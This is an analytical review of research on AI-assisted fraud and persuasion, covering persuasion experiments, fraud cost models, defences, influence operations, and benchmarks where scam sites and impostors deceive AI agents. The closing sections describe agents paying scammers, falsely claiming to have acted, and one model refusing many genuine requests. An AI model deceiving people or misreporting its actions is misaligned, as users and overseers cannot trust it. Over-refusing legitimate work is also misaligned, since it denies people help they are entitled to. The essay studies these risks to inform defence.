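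Chatbots also outperformed real campaign advertisements in this study. On college fees for illegal immigrants, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The video lasted a minute at most, while the median conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the extra time and attention.

### AI against people paid to persuade

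Comparisons between AI and human persuaders have given mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and attributed much of their disagreement to differences in context. The choice of human persuaders also matters, because outperforming bored survey participants is weak evidence of persuasive skill.

In the main study of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner who tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

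Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and human advice 59.9% of the time. The gap was largest when the advice favored a wrong answer, which people followed 45.7% of the time from Claude and 35.4% from humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right, compared with 55.1% when Claude tried to mislead them and 62.4% when a person did. In a follow-up study, the model DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, but it was more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers.

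Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, almost entirely on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Human persuaders saw no such drop. This is encouraging, but quiz takers had a fair chance to catch the model out because they knew many of the answers. By contrast, a romance-baiting target who tests the app with a small withdrawal gets evidence that the persona was right.

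*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders, in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The humans included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On the 100-point scale, AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, the tournament winners by 5.6, the canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary participants by 8.2.

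The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, and the gap narrowed to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

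A fraud persona has to work under much the same limits on speed and length. A supposed wine trader who answered every message immediately with 300 words of evidence would give himself away, and the agent that Gressel and colleagues built for their seven-day trial deliberately waited minutes before replying. The slowed-down AI is therefore the better guide to what a model could do in a private chat. It was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once. The "professor" of an investment group would not need these limits, because he is supposed to publish long market commentary.

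The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. After a conversation of about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, they gave 21 pence more on average than a control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by a little under 7 pence.

### Looking for a ceiling

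No one seems to have tested directly whether there is a limit to how persuasive AI can become, and the available numbers don't settle the question. In the 2025 British experiments, the best ordinary model moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the researchers estimated that a model optimised in every way they had tried would reach 15.9. In the 2026 experiments, AI averaged 13.9 points without such optimisation. The increase over 11.8 may partly reflect the choice of issues, because the debaters had picked ones on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and the AI argued the same ones.

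Gains may slow for several reasons. In the 2026 experiments, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that pattern continued, going from 37 claims to 74 would add only about as much as going from 18 to 37. There is also a limit to how much people can read in a quarter of an hour. And people who already agree have less room to be persuaded further. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants who began fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable.

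Neither reason limits what a model could achieve with more time or a different method. The experiments tested only models released before June 2026, so they can't show whether later models are further ahead.

Effects on opinion fade. Five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign that starts early but much less for theft, because a fraudster only needs the victim's belief to last until the transfer goes through.

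### What carries over to fraud

All these participants knew they were in a study. Lin's team told its participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and Liu and colleagues warned theirs that a partner's advice "may or may not be helpful". Such warnings could put people on their guard, so the results could understate how persuasive AI is in real fraud. But people in a university study also have good reason to think nobody will rob them, which could make the results overstate it. The finance study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to a real deception, because participants believed they were trying out an investment platform. But they could lose only about 50 cents of a bonus the researchers had given them.

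The conversations were also short, typically around 10 to 15 minutes where the researchers report their length. That is too short for the slow preparation that makes a request for someone's retirement savings seem reasonable. The seven-day trial is closer to fraud in this respect.

The weak effect of personalisation in the political experiments may not apply to fraud. In those experiments, personalisation meant fitting an argument to someone's opinions and background. Fraudsters use personal details for other purposes, such as deciding whether a target is worth the effort and remembering to ask about a sick cat. An experiment on arguments about taxation doesn't test whether that kind of attention works.

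A real target also sees more than text, whereas the chatbots had no app that displayed profits and no other "investors" to back them up. On the other hand, people already trust the charity Save the Children, while a fraudster has to build trust from nothing.

The hardest difference to correct for is that experiments report averages. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and nobody else moved. A political campaign might be equally happy with either. A fraudster would much prefer the second, because a target who becomes only slightly more trusting still won't pay, while one who is completely convinced may hand over all their money.

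Suppose a fraudster contacts 10,000 people and ten of them (0.1%) lose $100,000 each, for a total of $1 million. If a better model doubled the number of victims to 20, it would also double the fraudster's income. An experiment would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the groups in each subject area had at most about 1,200 people. An experiment of ordinary size could easily miss a change that would matter greatly to criminals and their victims.

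Individual quiz takers followed Claude's advice on anywhere from 10% to 100% of the questions, though some of that spread is luck because each person answered only ten. The researchers had to count everyone, including those who ignored the model, whereas a fraudster can drop such people early.

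## What limits the scale of AI fraud

Fraudsters drop unpromising targets because talking to them costs time or money. A conversation is worth starting only if

p(v − k) > c

where p is the chance that the target pays, v is the sum taken, k is the cost of collecting and laundering it, and c is the cost of the conversation. The fraudster bears c for every target but k only when money arrives.

Suppose a fraud takes $70 from each victim and collecting the money costs nothing. If each conversation takes $1 of labour, the fraud is profitable only if more than 1.4% of targets pay. In Squire's marketplace test, where a language model plays the fraudster, a conversation costs 1.5 cents. At that cost, about one target in 4,700 is enough. Cheaper conversations also make smaller thefts worthwhile. If one target in 1,000 pays, the fraud must take more than $1,000 from each victim when a conversation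 costs $1, but only $15 when it costs 1.5 cents.

Whether AI has lowered c for the scam compounds is less clear, because insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than models. The saving is probably larger for fraudsters without a captive workforce.

### Why fraudsters look for credulous people

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this kind of reasoning to explain an odd feature of an old email scam, in which a stranger offers the recipient a share of a hidden fortune. In one online collection of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. Nigeria is so well known for the scam that naming it puts most readers off, so a fraudster who wanted as many replies as possible would pick somewhere else.

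Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the fraudster wants fewer replies from better prospects. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to carry on a long correspondence with each person who replies. People who grow suspicious halfway through use up that labour and pay nothing, so an absurd story helps the fraudster by driving most of them away at the start.

Herley's rule for pursuing a target is the one above in different notation. He writes G for the profit from a victim after the cost of the conversation, so G = v − k − c. Pursuing a target makes sense if pG > (1 − p)c, and adding pc to both sides gives p(v − k) > c.

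Fraudsters can't observe p, so they have to guess from clues who will pay. Targeting more people reaches more payers but also more people who will never pay. At the most profitable point, targeting slightly more people adds (1 − d)/d × c/G percentage points of the payers for each percentage point of the non-payers, where d is the share of payers in the population. The table restates two of Herley's examples for a theft worth $10 after laundering, then applies his formula to a cheaper conversation. It assumes that the fraudster ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time.

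| Payers in the population | Cost of a conversation | Payers pursued | Non-payers pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 cents | 82% | 18% |

When payers become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls 24-fold, because the fraudster also gives up on two-thirds of the payers who remain. Cutting the cost of conversation to 10 cents makes most of them worth pursuing again. The number of victims then rises 2.4-fold and profit about 3.6-fold, while the number of people drawn into a conversation rises almost twelvefold. On these assumptions, cheaper conversation would increase attempted fraud much more than successful fraud.

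Cheaper conversations would also help newcomers survive a run of bad luck. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000. Those conversations would cost $20,000 at $20 each, the figure in Herley's example, but only $200 at 20 cents each.

Fraudsters who can hold conversations with little effort have less need for an absurd opening, so they can use a plausible one that more cautious people will answer. This is a prediction from theory. Herley had no access to fraudsters' accounts, and some fraudsters may mention Nigeria only because they copy old emails. The general idea has some support, since the compounds screen targets before spending weeks on them.

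### Accounts, phone numbers and payment routes

The rule covers one target at a time and leaves out much of what a fraudster needs to reach thousands, such as accounts to send messages from. If an account costs $5 and the platform bans it after 100 conversations, it adds 5 cents to each conversation, more than three times the cost of the model. In the $70 example, one target in about 1,100 must then pay for the fraud to break even. If accounts or phone numbers are scarce as well as expensive, the fraudster has to save them for the best targets, however cheap the model is.

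The fraudster also has to collect and launder the money. If this costs $60 for each $70 payment, then even at 1.5 cents per conversation, about one target in 670 must pay for the fraud to break even. If it costs $70, the fraud can't make a profit, however cheap the model is.

Large syndicates can buy laundering as a service. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it (Bloomberg Government, *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime*, 2026). With that much capacity for sale, the need to launder money may limit small groups without contacts more than scam compounds.

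The chance of payment, p, can also change. If cheap models lead many fraudsters to contact the same people, those people may learn to ignore strangers, which would lower p for every fraudster.

### What counts as an AI-related loss

People reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes $893 million of this, or 4.3%, as AI-related. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and romance and other confidence scams account for $19 million. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so some romance-baiting cases are probably counted as investment fraud.

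The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. Shadow AI Watch quotes the FBI as telling The Register that it relies on complainants' statements and the keywords in them. The label therefore depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. Someone who read fluent, machine-translated messages for weeks may not know that AI was involved. A victim of a fake "AI trading platform" would probably mention AI even if people had written every message.

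AI-related investment losses are so small next to the total of more than $8 billion that the FBI argues many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. But the figures would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI. The insiders' routine use of ChatGPT is better evidence that the "AI-related" label misses cases. Even a label that caught every fraud involving AI would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because a worker who polished a message with ChatGPT might have got the money without it.

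The average loss in AI-related complaints is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the gap arises because a large share of AI-related complaints involve investment fraud, where losses are high with or without AI, so the gap is not strong evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative. When losses reported to the FBI are divided by complaint counts for each type of crime, the average is higher for AI-related complaints in some types and lower in others.

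| Average loss per complaint, 2025 | AI-related | All |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Confidence and romance | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Business email compromise means tricking a company, or someone dealing with one, into sending a payment to the wrong account. The average loss in AI-related cases of this crime comes from only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could explain it. The FBI's breakdown by crime type accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints.

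Worldwide losses are much less certain. A widely cited figure for 2025 is $442 billion, which INTERPOL attributes to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. In a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, INTERPOL calls it "one estimate" and warns that many victims never report their losses. Applying the FBI's 4.3% to this total would give an unreliable result, because both numbers are doubtful.

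### Whether scams that use AI earn more

Chainalysis tried to compare scams with and without AI by looking for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that these operations took in $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 for those not linked to such purchases.

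This label has the same weakness as the FBI's, but it depends on what Chainalysis can see rather than on what victims notice. DIGIT describes the comparison group as scams without "visible links to AI". A syndicate that uses free ChatGPT accounts, pays by card or downloads an open model would fall into that group. Chainalysis therefore compared operations whose AI purchases it could trace with all the others.

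Differences in size could explain the gap. A large operation has more money to spend on AI tools and more staff to use them. It also makes more transactions, so Chainalysis is more likely to find a payment to an AI vendor among them. And because the figures are for revenue per operation, an operation with 4.5 times the staff could show 4.5 times the revenue without being more efficient.

INTERPOL (2026) warned in March that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". Chainalysis reported the same multiple, so INTERPOL may be repeating its result. If so, "profitable" is the wrong word, because Chainalysis measured revenue, not profit. A more convincing study would follow operations before and after they first bought AI tools, and compare them with similar operations that bought the tools later.

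### Making conversation more expensive

Defences can act on any term in the rule, but they will struggle to offset a 67-fold fall in c, from $1 to 1.5 cents. If a defence halved every target's chance of paying, a fraudster with a cheap model would still find almost everyone worth contacting. It would, however, halve the losses among the people contacted, so the money saved is a better measure of a defence than the number of attempts it deters.

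Removing fraudulent accounts raises c and limits how many conversations a fraudster can hold. A ban hurts a romance-baiting team most in the first few days, when losing the account also means losing the target. The compounds move targets to a private chat early, so a later ban on the dating app does them little harm unless the app also warns everyone the banned account had written to.

Posing as a victim to waste fraudsters' time began as a hobby that people did by hand, and bots can now do it. Herley suggests using false targets because they make the people who would pay harder to find. In one of his examples, payers become ten times rarer, falling from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the number of victims falls 45-fold. Bots would have a smaller effect, because most of that fall comes from there being ten times fewer payers, and bots only add decoys. By the same formula, making payers ten times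 rarer with bots would cut the number of payers pursued by a factor of about 4.5, and would take nine bots for every real person.

Cheap models weaken this defence further, because a thousand wasted conversations at 1.5 cents each cost the fraudster only $15. Bots could do more damage if they got past the model and reached the skilled staff who handle the Sinker stage, but fraudsters could respond by asking for something a bot can't easily provide, such as a video call or a small first payment.

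### Stopping the money

The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money before the thieves can move it, which reduces v. In 2025 it handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million. That was 58% of the money in those cases, but only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

This method works poorly against long-running fraud, because victims often discover it weeks after they have paid. Only 64 of the team's 642 cases with victims aged 60 or over concerned investment fraud, although it caused $3.5 billion of that age group's $7.7 billion in losses.

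Sharing information about one fraud can help stop another. In March 2025 a buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the team had the account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank alerted the Oregon bank, which recalled the transfer. Fraudsters can avoid this by using a new account for each theft, which raises k. They can also split the money among many accounts. The FBI reports that thieves who take over a victim's bank account may make 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once.

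Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026) point out in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* that account freezes often come after the thieves have withdrawn the money, so speed matters. Their system, developed with members of the Korean police, uses language models to pass information from victims' reports to police, banks and security teams. Small models trained on police data beat commercial ones at tasks such as picking out account numbers and false identities. But they had difficulty summarising long emergency reports, which is one of the steps meant to speed up a freeze. These laboratory results do not show how much money the system would save.

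Authorities can also target the launderers. Burns Koven (2026), in Chainalysis' testimony to the US Senate, argued that authorities can cut scam networks off from the financial system by tracing cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis sells such tracing, so it has an interest in this approach. Still, the cost model supports targeting launderers, because a high enough k makes fraud unprofitable even when conversations are free.

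### Warning the target

Other defences are meant to lower p. A payment delay gives the target time to consult someone, but the fraudster can use that time too, as "Ancel Mali" did when Shreya Datta's employer delayed her retirement money.

Rules requiring banks to repay victims limit fraud less directly, because the fraudster still keeps the money. The rules give banks a reason to question suspicious payments, which should lower p, but they could also raise p if customers take less care because they expect a refund.

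The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people who seem to be in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much they would otherwise have sent, though in one case agents stopped a man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings.

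Fraudsters have responded by impersonating the people who give the warnings. The FBI describes scammers who pose as its staff on social media, much like the fake recovery service that OpenAI found. People who complained about recovery scams reported $1.4 billion in losses in 2025, though this may include money lost in the original frauds. Such impostors also make people suspicious of genuine calls from FBI agents.

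A language model could give warnings during the conversation. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested five models on 300 invented conversations between a renter and someone offering a home. The offer was a scam in 240 of them and honest in 60. The models read each conversation as it unfolded and chose at up to five points whether to let it continue, advise the renter to verify something, warn them, or stop the conversation. The researchers counted anything but "continue" as an intervention.

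| Model | Scams with an intervention | Honest offers with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

No model encouraged the renter to do something unsafe, but this result is uninformative for Qwen because it never intervened. When the other models intervened, they nearly always did so before the scammer asked for documents or a fee. This is encouraging after the failure of filters that check one message at a time, although a request for an application fee is easier to recognise as a risk than weeks of affectionate messages.

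Claude often intervened for the wrong reason. In 60 of the scams, the supposed agent had no control over the property, whether or not their stated identity was real. Claude intervened in 51 of these cases but correctly identified the problem in only 16 when it first intervened. This matters because a renter who checks the agent's identity and is reassured to find a real person may be more willing to pay.

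Even a low rate of false alarms adds up when most conversations are honest. If 100 of 10,000 rental conversations were scams, Claude would, at its measured rates, intervene in about 96 of the scams and 165 of the honest conversations, so most of its interventions would be mistaken. The figure of 165 is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 60 cases.

Xu and colleagues used fixed scripts and no human targets, so they measured the advice but not its effect on p. A real fraudster could explain away a warning or move to a phone call that the model can't monitor. The target also has to give the model access to the conversation, and a fraudster who has spent weeks earning their trust can ask them not to.

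## Does fraud preview persuasion for other ends?

Fraudsters want money, but somebody with other aims could use the same personas, staged groups and patient conversation to win votes, obtain secrets or get into a company's systems. An AI system might even use them for an aim of its own. The argument that fraud is an early sign of all this has five premises:

1. AI can do the conversational work of a long deception.
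2. That labour was a main limit on how many people anyone could deceive in this way.
3. AI can also coordinate the personas and channels.
4. The methods carry over from money to votes, secrets, access or an AI system's own aims.
5. Defences will not offset the gain.

The seven-day trial and the dating-app network support premise 1, though nobody has shown a model keeping up a deception for months. Premise 2 holds for fraudsters who pay wages, but less clearly for compounds with captive workers. The need for accounts and money laundering also limits scale. Premise 3 has the least support because no known fraud has left the orchestration to a model, although models have made similar decisions in extortion and phishing. Premise 5 is undecided because nobody has measured how well defences work against a whole campaign.

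Premise 4 covers several aims that differ in ways a persuader would care about.

| Aim | Whom the operator must deceive | How the operator knows it worked | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A few people, almost anywhere | The payment arrives | Sometimes, if a bank freezes it quickly |
| Votes | Thousands of voters in one place, or a few people with an audience | Polls and results, which have many other causes | Rarely before the vote |
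| Secrets | Often one person with the right knowledge | The document arrives | No |
| Access | Often one person or AI agent with the right permissions | The login works | A new password stops it, but does not repair the damage |

Some of the most useful defences against fraud act on the payment, such as a bank freezing a transfer. They do not work against persuasion for other ends, even when it uses the same methods. If someone is persuaded to reveal a secret, for example, the disclosure cannot be undone.

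### Why votes are harder than money

A fraudster who talks to 10,000 people can make a living if ten of them pay, whoever they are and wherever they live. But in an election with five million voters, a side that trails by one percentage point is 50,000 votes behind. Each voter who switches sides closes the gap by two votes, so about 25,000 would have to switch. At the fraudster's rate of one in 1,000, that would take conversations with 25 million people, five times the number who vote.

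The rate could well be higher, since people lose nothing by changing their vote, while handing over their savings may ruin them. The operator in this example needs to win over one voter in 200. Chatbots have shifted opinions by more than that in experiments, but the participants had agreed to have the conversation. Fraudsters can also drop everyone who ignores them, but a political operator can't, because those people still vote.

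Fraudsters also find out quickly what works, because they can see whether the money arrives. Political operators get no such signal, and even specialists can misjudge their results. In October 2024, OpenAI placed an apparently Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged. The operation's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them.

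An operator can partly get around this problem by testing messages on survey participants, as persuasion researchers do. But people may not vote the way they answer a survey, and the opinions that chatbots changed in experiments mostly reverted within months.

A persuader with a good case may not need deceit. Chatbots in the political experiments changed minds with facts and arguments, and a party could use such chatbots openly. Fraudsters have to deceive, because nobody would knowingly deposit money on a fake trading platform. The persuasion experiments are therefore a better guide to open campaigning than fraud is.

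Covert campaigns are different because they need false people and institutions, as fraud does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them or what they want. Even an operation that uses true arguments must then lie about its source. The Russian accounts in that case promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OPCOPRO, the investment fraud with the staged WhatsApp group, used the names of well-known banks in much the same way.

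### One person is enough for espionage

These objections barely apply to the theft of secrets or access. A spy may need only one employee to send a document or reveal a password, knows at once whether the attempt worked, and usually has to lie about who is asking.

People already use AI for approaches of this kind. The cases that OpenAI published in June 2025 included "deceptive employment schemes" and Chinese operatives who posed as journalists and used ChatGPT for translation and research on cyberattacks, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operation that impersonated hiring managers from real companies to get personal information from job seekers, mostly in Eastern Europe. The operators pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite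 it as a native speaker would. Scam-compound workers use ChatGPT in the same way, but to get money. Anthropic did not confirm that the operation deceived anyone.

However, the small number of targets weakens the argument about scale. If only five people have access to a laboratory's designs, a government can assign an officer to each of them for months. Labour was never the main limit on that kind of spying, so automating the conversation changes little. Automation matters more for minor targets, such as a clerk whose password is worth $500. That password does not justify weeks of an officer's work, but it may justify spending a few dollars on a model. On this reasoning, AI would spread espionage to people who were previously not worth the effort, without making it much easier to recruit the most valuable sources.

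### A model that directed 100 accounts

The clearest known case of a model coordinating an influence operation is the main case in Anthropic's 2025 report. A commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries, and gave each account a persona with its own political views. Claude decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post by a real user. It also wrote the comments in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures.

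Claude chose which posts each persona responded to and how, which is the kind of decision that managers make in a scam compound. It did not run the whole operation, since the aims came from the clients' interests. Still, this is closer to automated orchestration than any fraud on public record, and it gives premise 3 some support that the fraud cases do not provide.

These coordinated accounts each made small contributions to many people's feeds, whereas a multi-channel fraud uses all its channels to target one person. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude led any particular reader from a post to a private chat and then to a request.

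The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. None of their content went viral, though Anthropic says the operator preferred long-term engagement to virality. An engagement could be as slight as a single like, and nobody measured whether opinions changed, so the number of people persuaded is unknown.

Later operators also found it easier to automate their work than to gain an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several platforms. They belonged to a set of campaigns linked to China, one of which tried to stir up opposition to American data centres. OpenAI found no evidence that that campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. In 2024 remarks carried by LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, said that AI helps operators produce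 and translate material, but that they still struggle if they can't get it in front of people in a credible way.

### Two campaigns that reached further

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign that did find an audience. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI put the Russian campaign in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale and the Iranian one in Category 4. Few earlier operations had risen above Category 2.

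The Russian operators used a persona called Mia Clark to run a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. The researchers they hired in Latin America produced most of the centre's material, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

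The campaign got its high rating through a much simpler trick. The operators claimed to have posed as Lima's education authority in emails to schools in Peru, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles hate. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

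If the operators' account is true, they needed to deceive only a few school staff, and journalists and a politician then spread the result for them. Political deception can therefore sometimes work like fraud, with a handful of victims who matter a great deal. But this deception did not need weeks of conversation, and people could have written the email without a language model.

The Iranian campaign allows a rough comparison of two channels, because the same operators used both. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also posted batches of comments on social media, but these got few likes or replies. OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category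 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Operations that place material in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. The articles probably gained credibility from editors the operators did not control, much as the fraudulent share groups gained it from a real stock exchange. But the operators also put more work into an article than into a comment, so the channel may not explain the whole difference.

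AI helped the two campaigns in different ways. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians mostly used AI to save themselves work. It gave the Iranians English authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which Linvill thinks would have been much harder for them a few years ago. OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

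The Breakout Scale measures how far a story spreads, not how many people believe it. A government's denial shows that officials were worried about a rumour, but the public may not have believed it. The operators' own reports are also poor evidence, since OpenAI found the Russian operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. Scam-compound workers also have superiors to satisfy, but they can't exaggerate as easily because their managers can see how much money has arrived.

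The evidence on whether fraud previews the persuasion of voters is therefore mixed. Political operations also use false institutions and personas, but Russian operators were doing so before language models could help. Neither campaign is known to have used long private conversations, the part of fraud that AI may change most.

### AI agents as targets

People now let AI agents shop, pay and manage accounts for them, so a fraudster can get money or a password by deceiving the agent instead of the person. Two studies from November 2026 tested how often this works.

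*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages from sites that victims and authorities had reported, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Six models controlled a browser and received ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. An agent counted as deceived if it took the step the fraudster wanted, such as paying a deposit or entering a password. Every scam site showed some sign of the fraud before that step. The researchers had to add the sign themselves on about half of the sites, partly because real scams often become obvious only after payment.

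The sites deceived GPT-5.6 Luna in 11% of attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%, with the other four models in between. Agents complied with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Most of the six were smaller, cheaper models, so their makers' strongest models may do better.

In 45% of the failures, the agent had mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models recognised 97% of the scams. Deceived agents that had expressed a concern usually justified the payment by citing the user's request, as though an instruction to book a rental covered any terms the website added. Shreya Datta paid because she believed that the trading app was genuine,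 whereas an agent may describe what is wrong with a site and pay anyway.

A one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points in the three models that received it, and cut the completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. So these agents' main weakness is failing to act on what they can already recognise. Fake reviews and seals, which are meant to reassure people, did not seem to help the scammers. When the researchers removed them, deception rose by 5 points, though chance could explain the change.

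Unlike a website, an impostor in a chat can respond to an agent's doubts. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 impersonate people the user might trust and message the user's agent to ask for money or sensitive information. The agent could use more than 30 simulated apps, including a payment service, a contact list and a password manager. The impostor usually began with a small request, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and worked up to thousands, much as romance-baiting begins with a small deposit.

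The 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, had four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the agent could contact relatives who would truthfully deny the story. At the third level it had no way to check, and at the fourth the impostor's accomplices answered and confirmed the lie. The table shows results for six of the 11 models on the Chinese tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Average loss per task | Suspicious claims checked | False claims to have acted |
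|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 9.5% | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 17.9% | 195 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 11.5% | 287 |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 31.6% | 246 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 9.9% | 120 |

The largest loss in a single conversation was more than ¥40,000. On the English tasks, on which GPT-6 was not tested, attacks succeeded between 38.8% and 94.4% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 18.1% in Chinese to 43.1% in English, while Gemini 3.1's fell to 38.8%, so results in one language do not reliably predict results in another.

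Attacks succeeded much more often when the agent couldn't check the story. Some models did even worse when the attacker had accomplices. An agent would contact a relative, who confirmed the false story, and then go ahead with more confidence. The same thing happened to the Arup employee when he joined the video call.

Some of the low rates reflect general caution rather than skill at spotting fraud. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of a separate set of genuine requests from real contacts. With an added safety instruction, it fell for only 0.6% of the Chinese attacks but refused 55% of the genuine requests.

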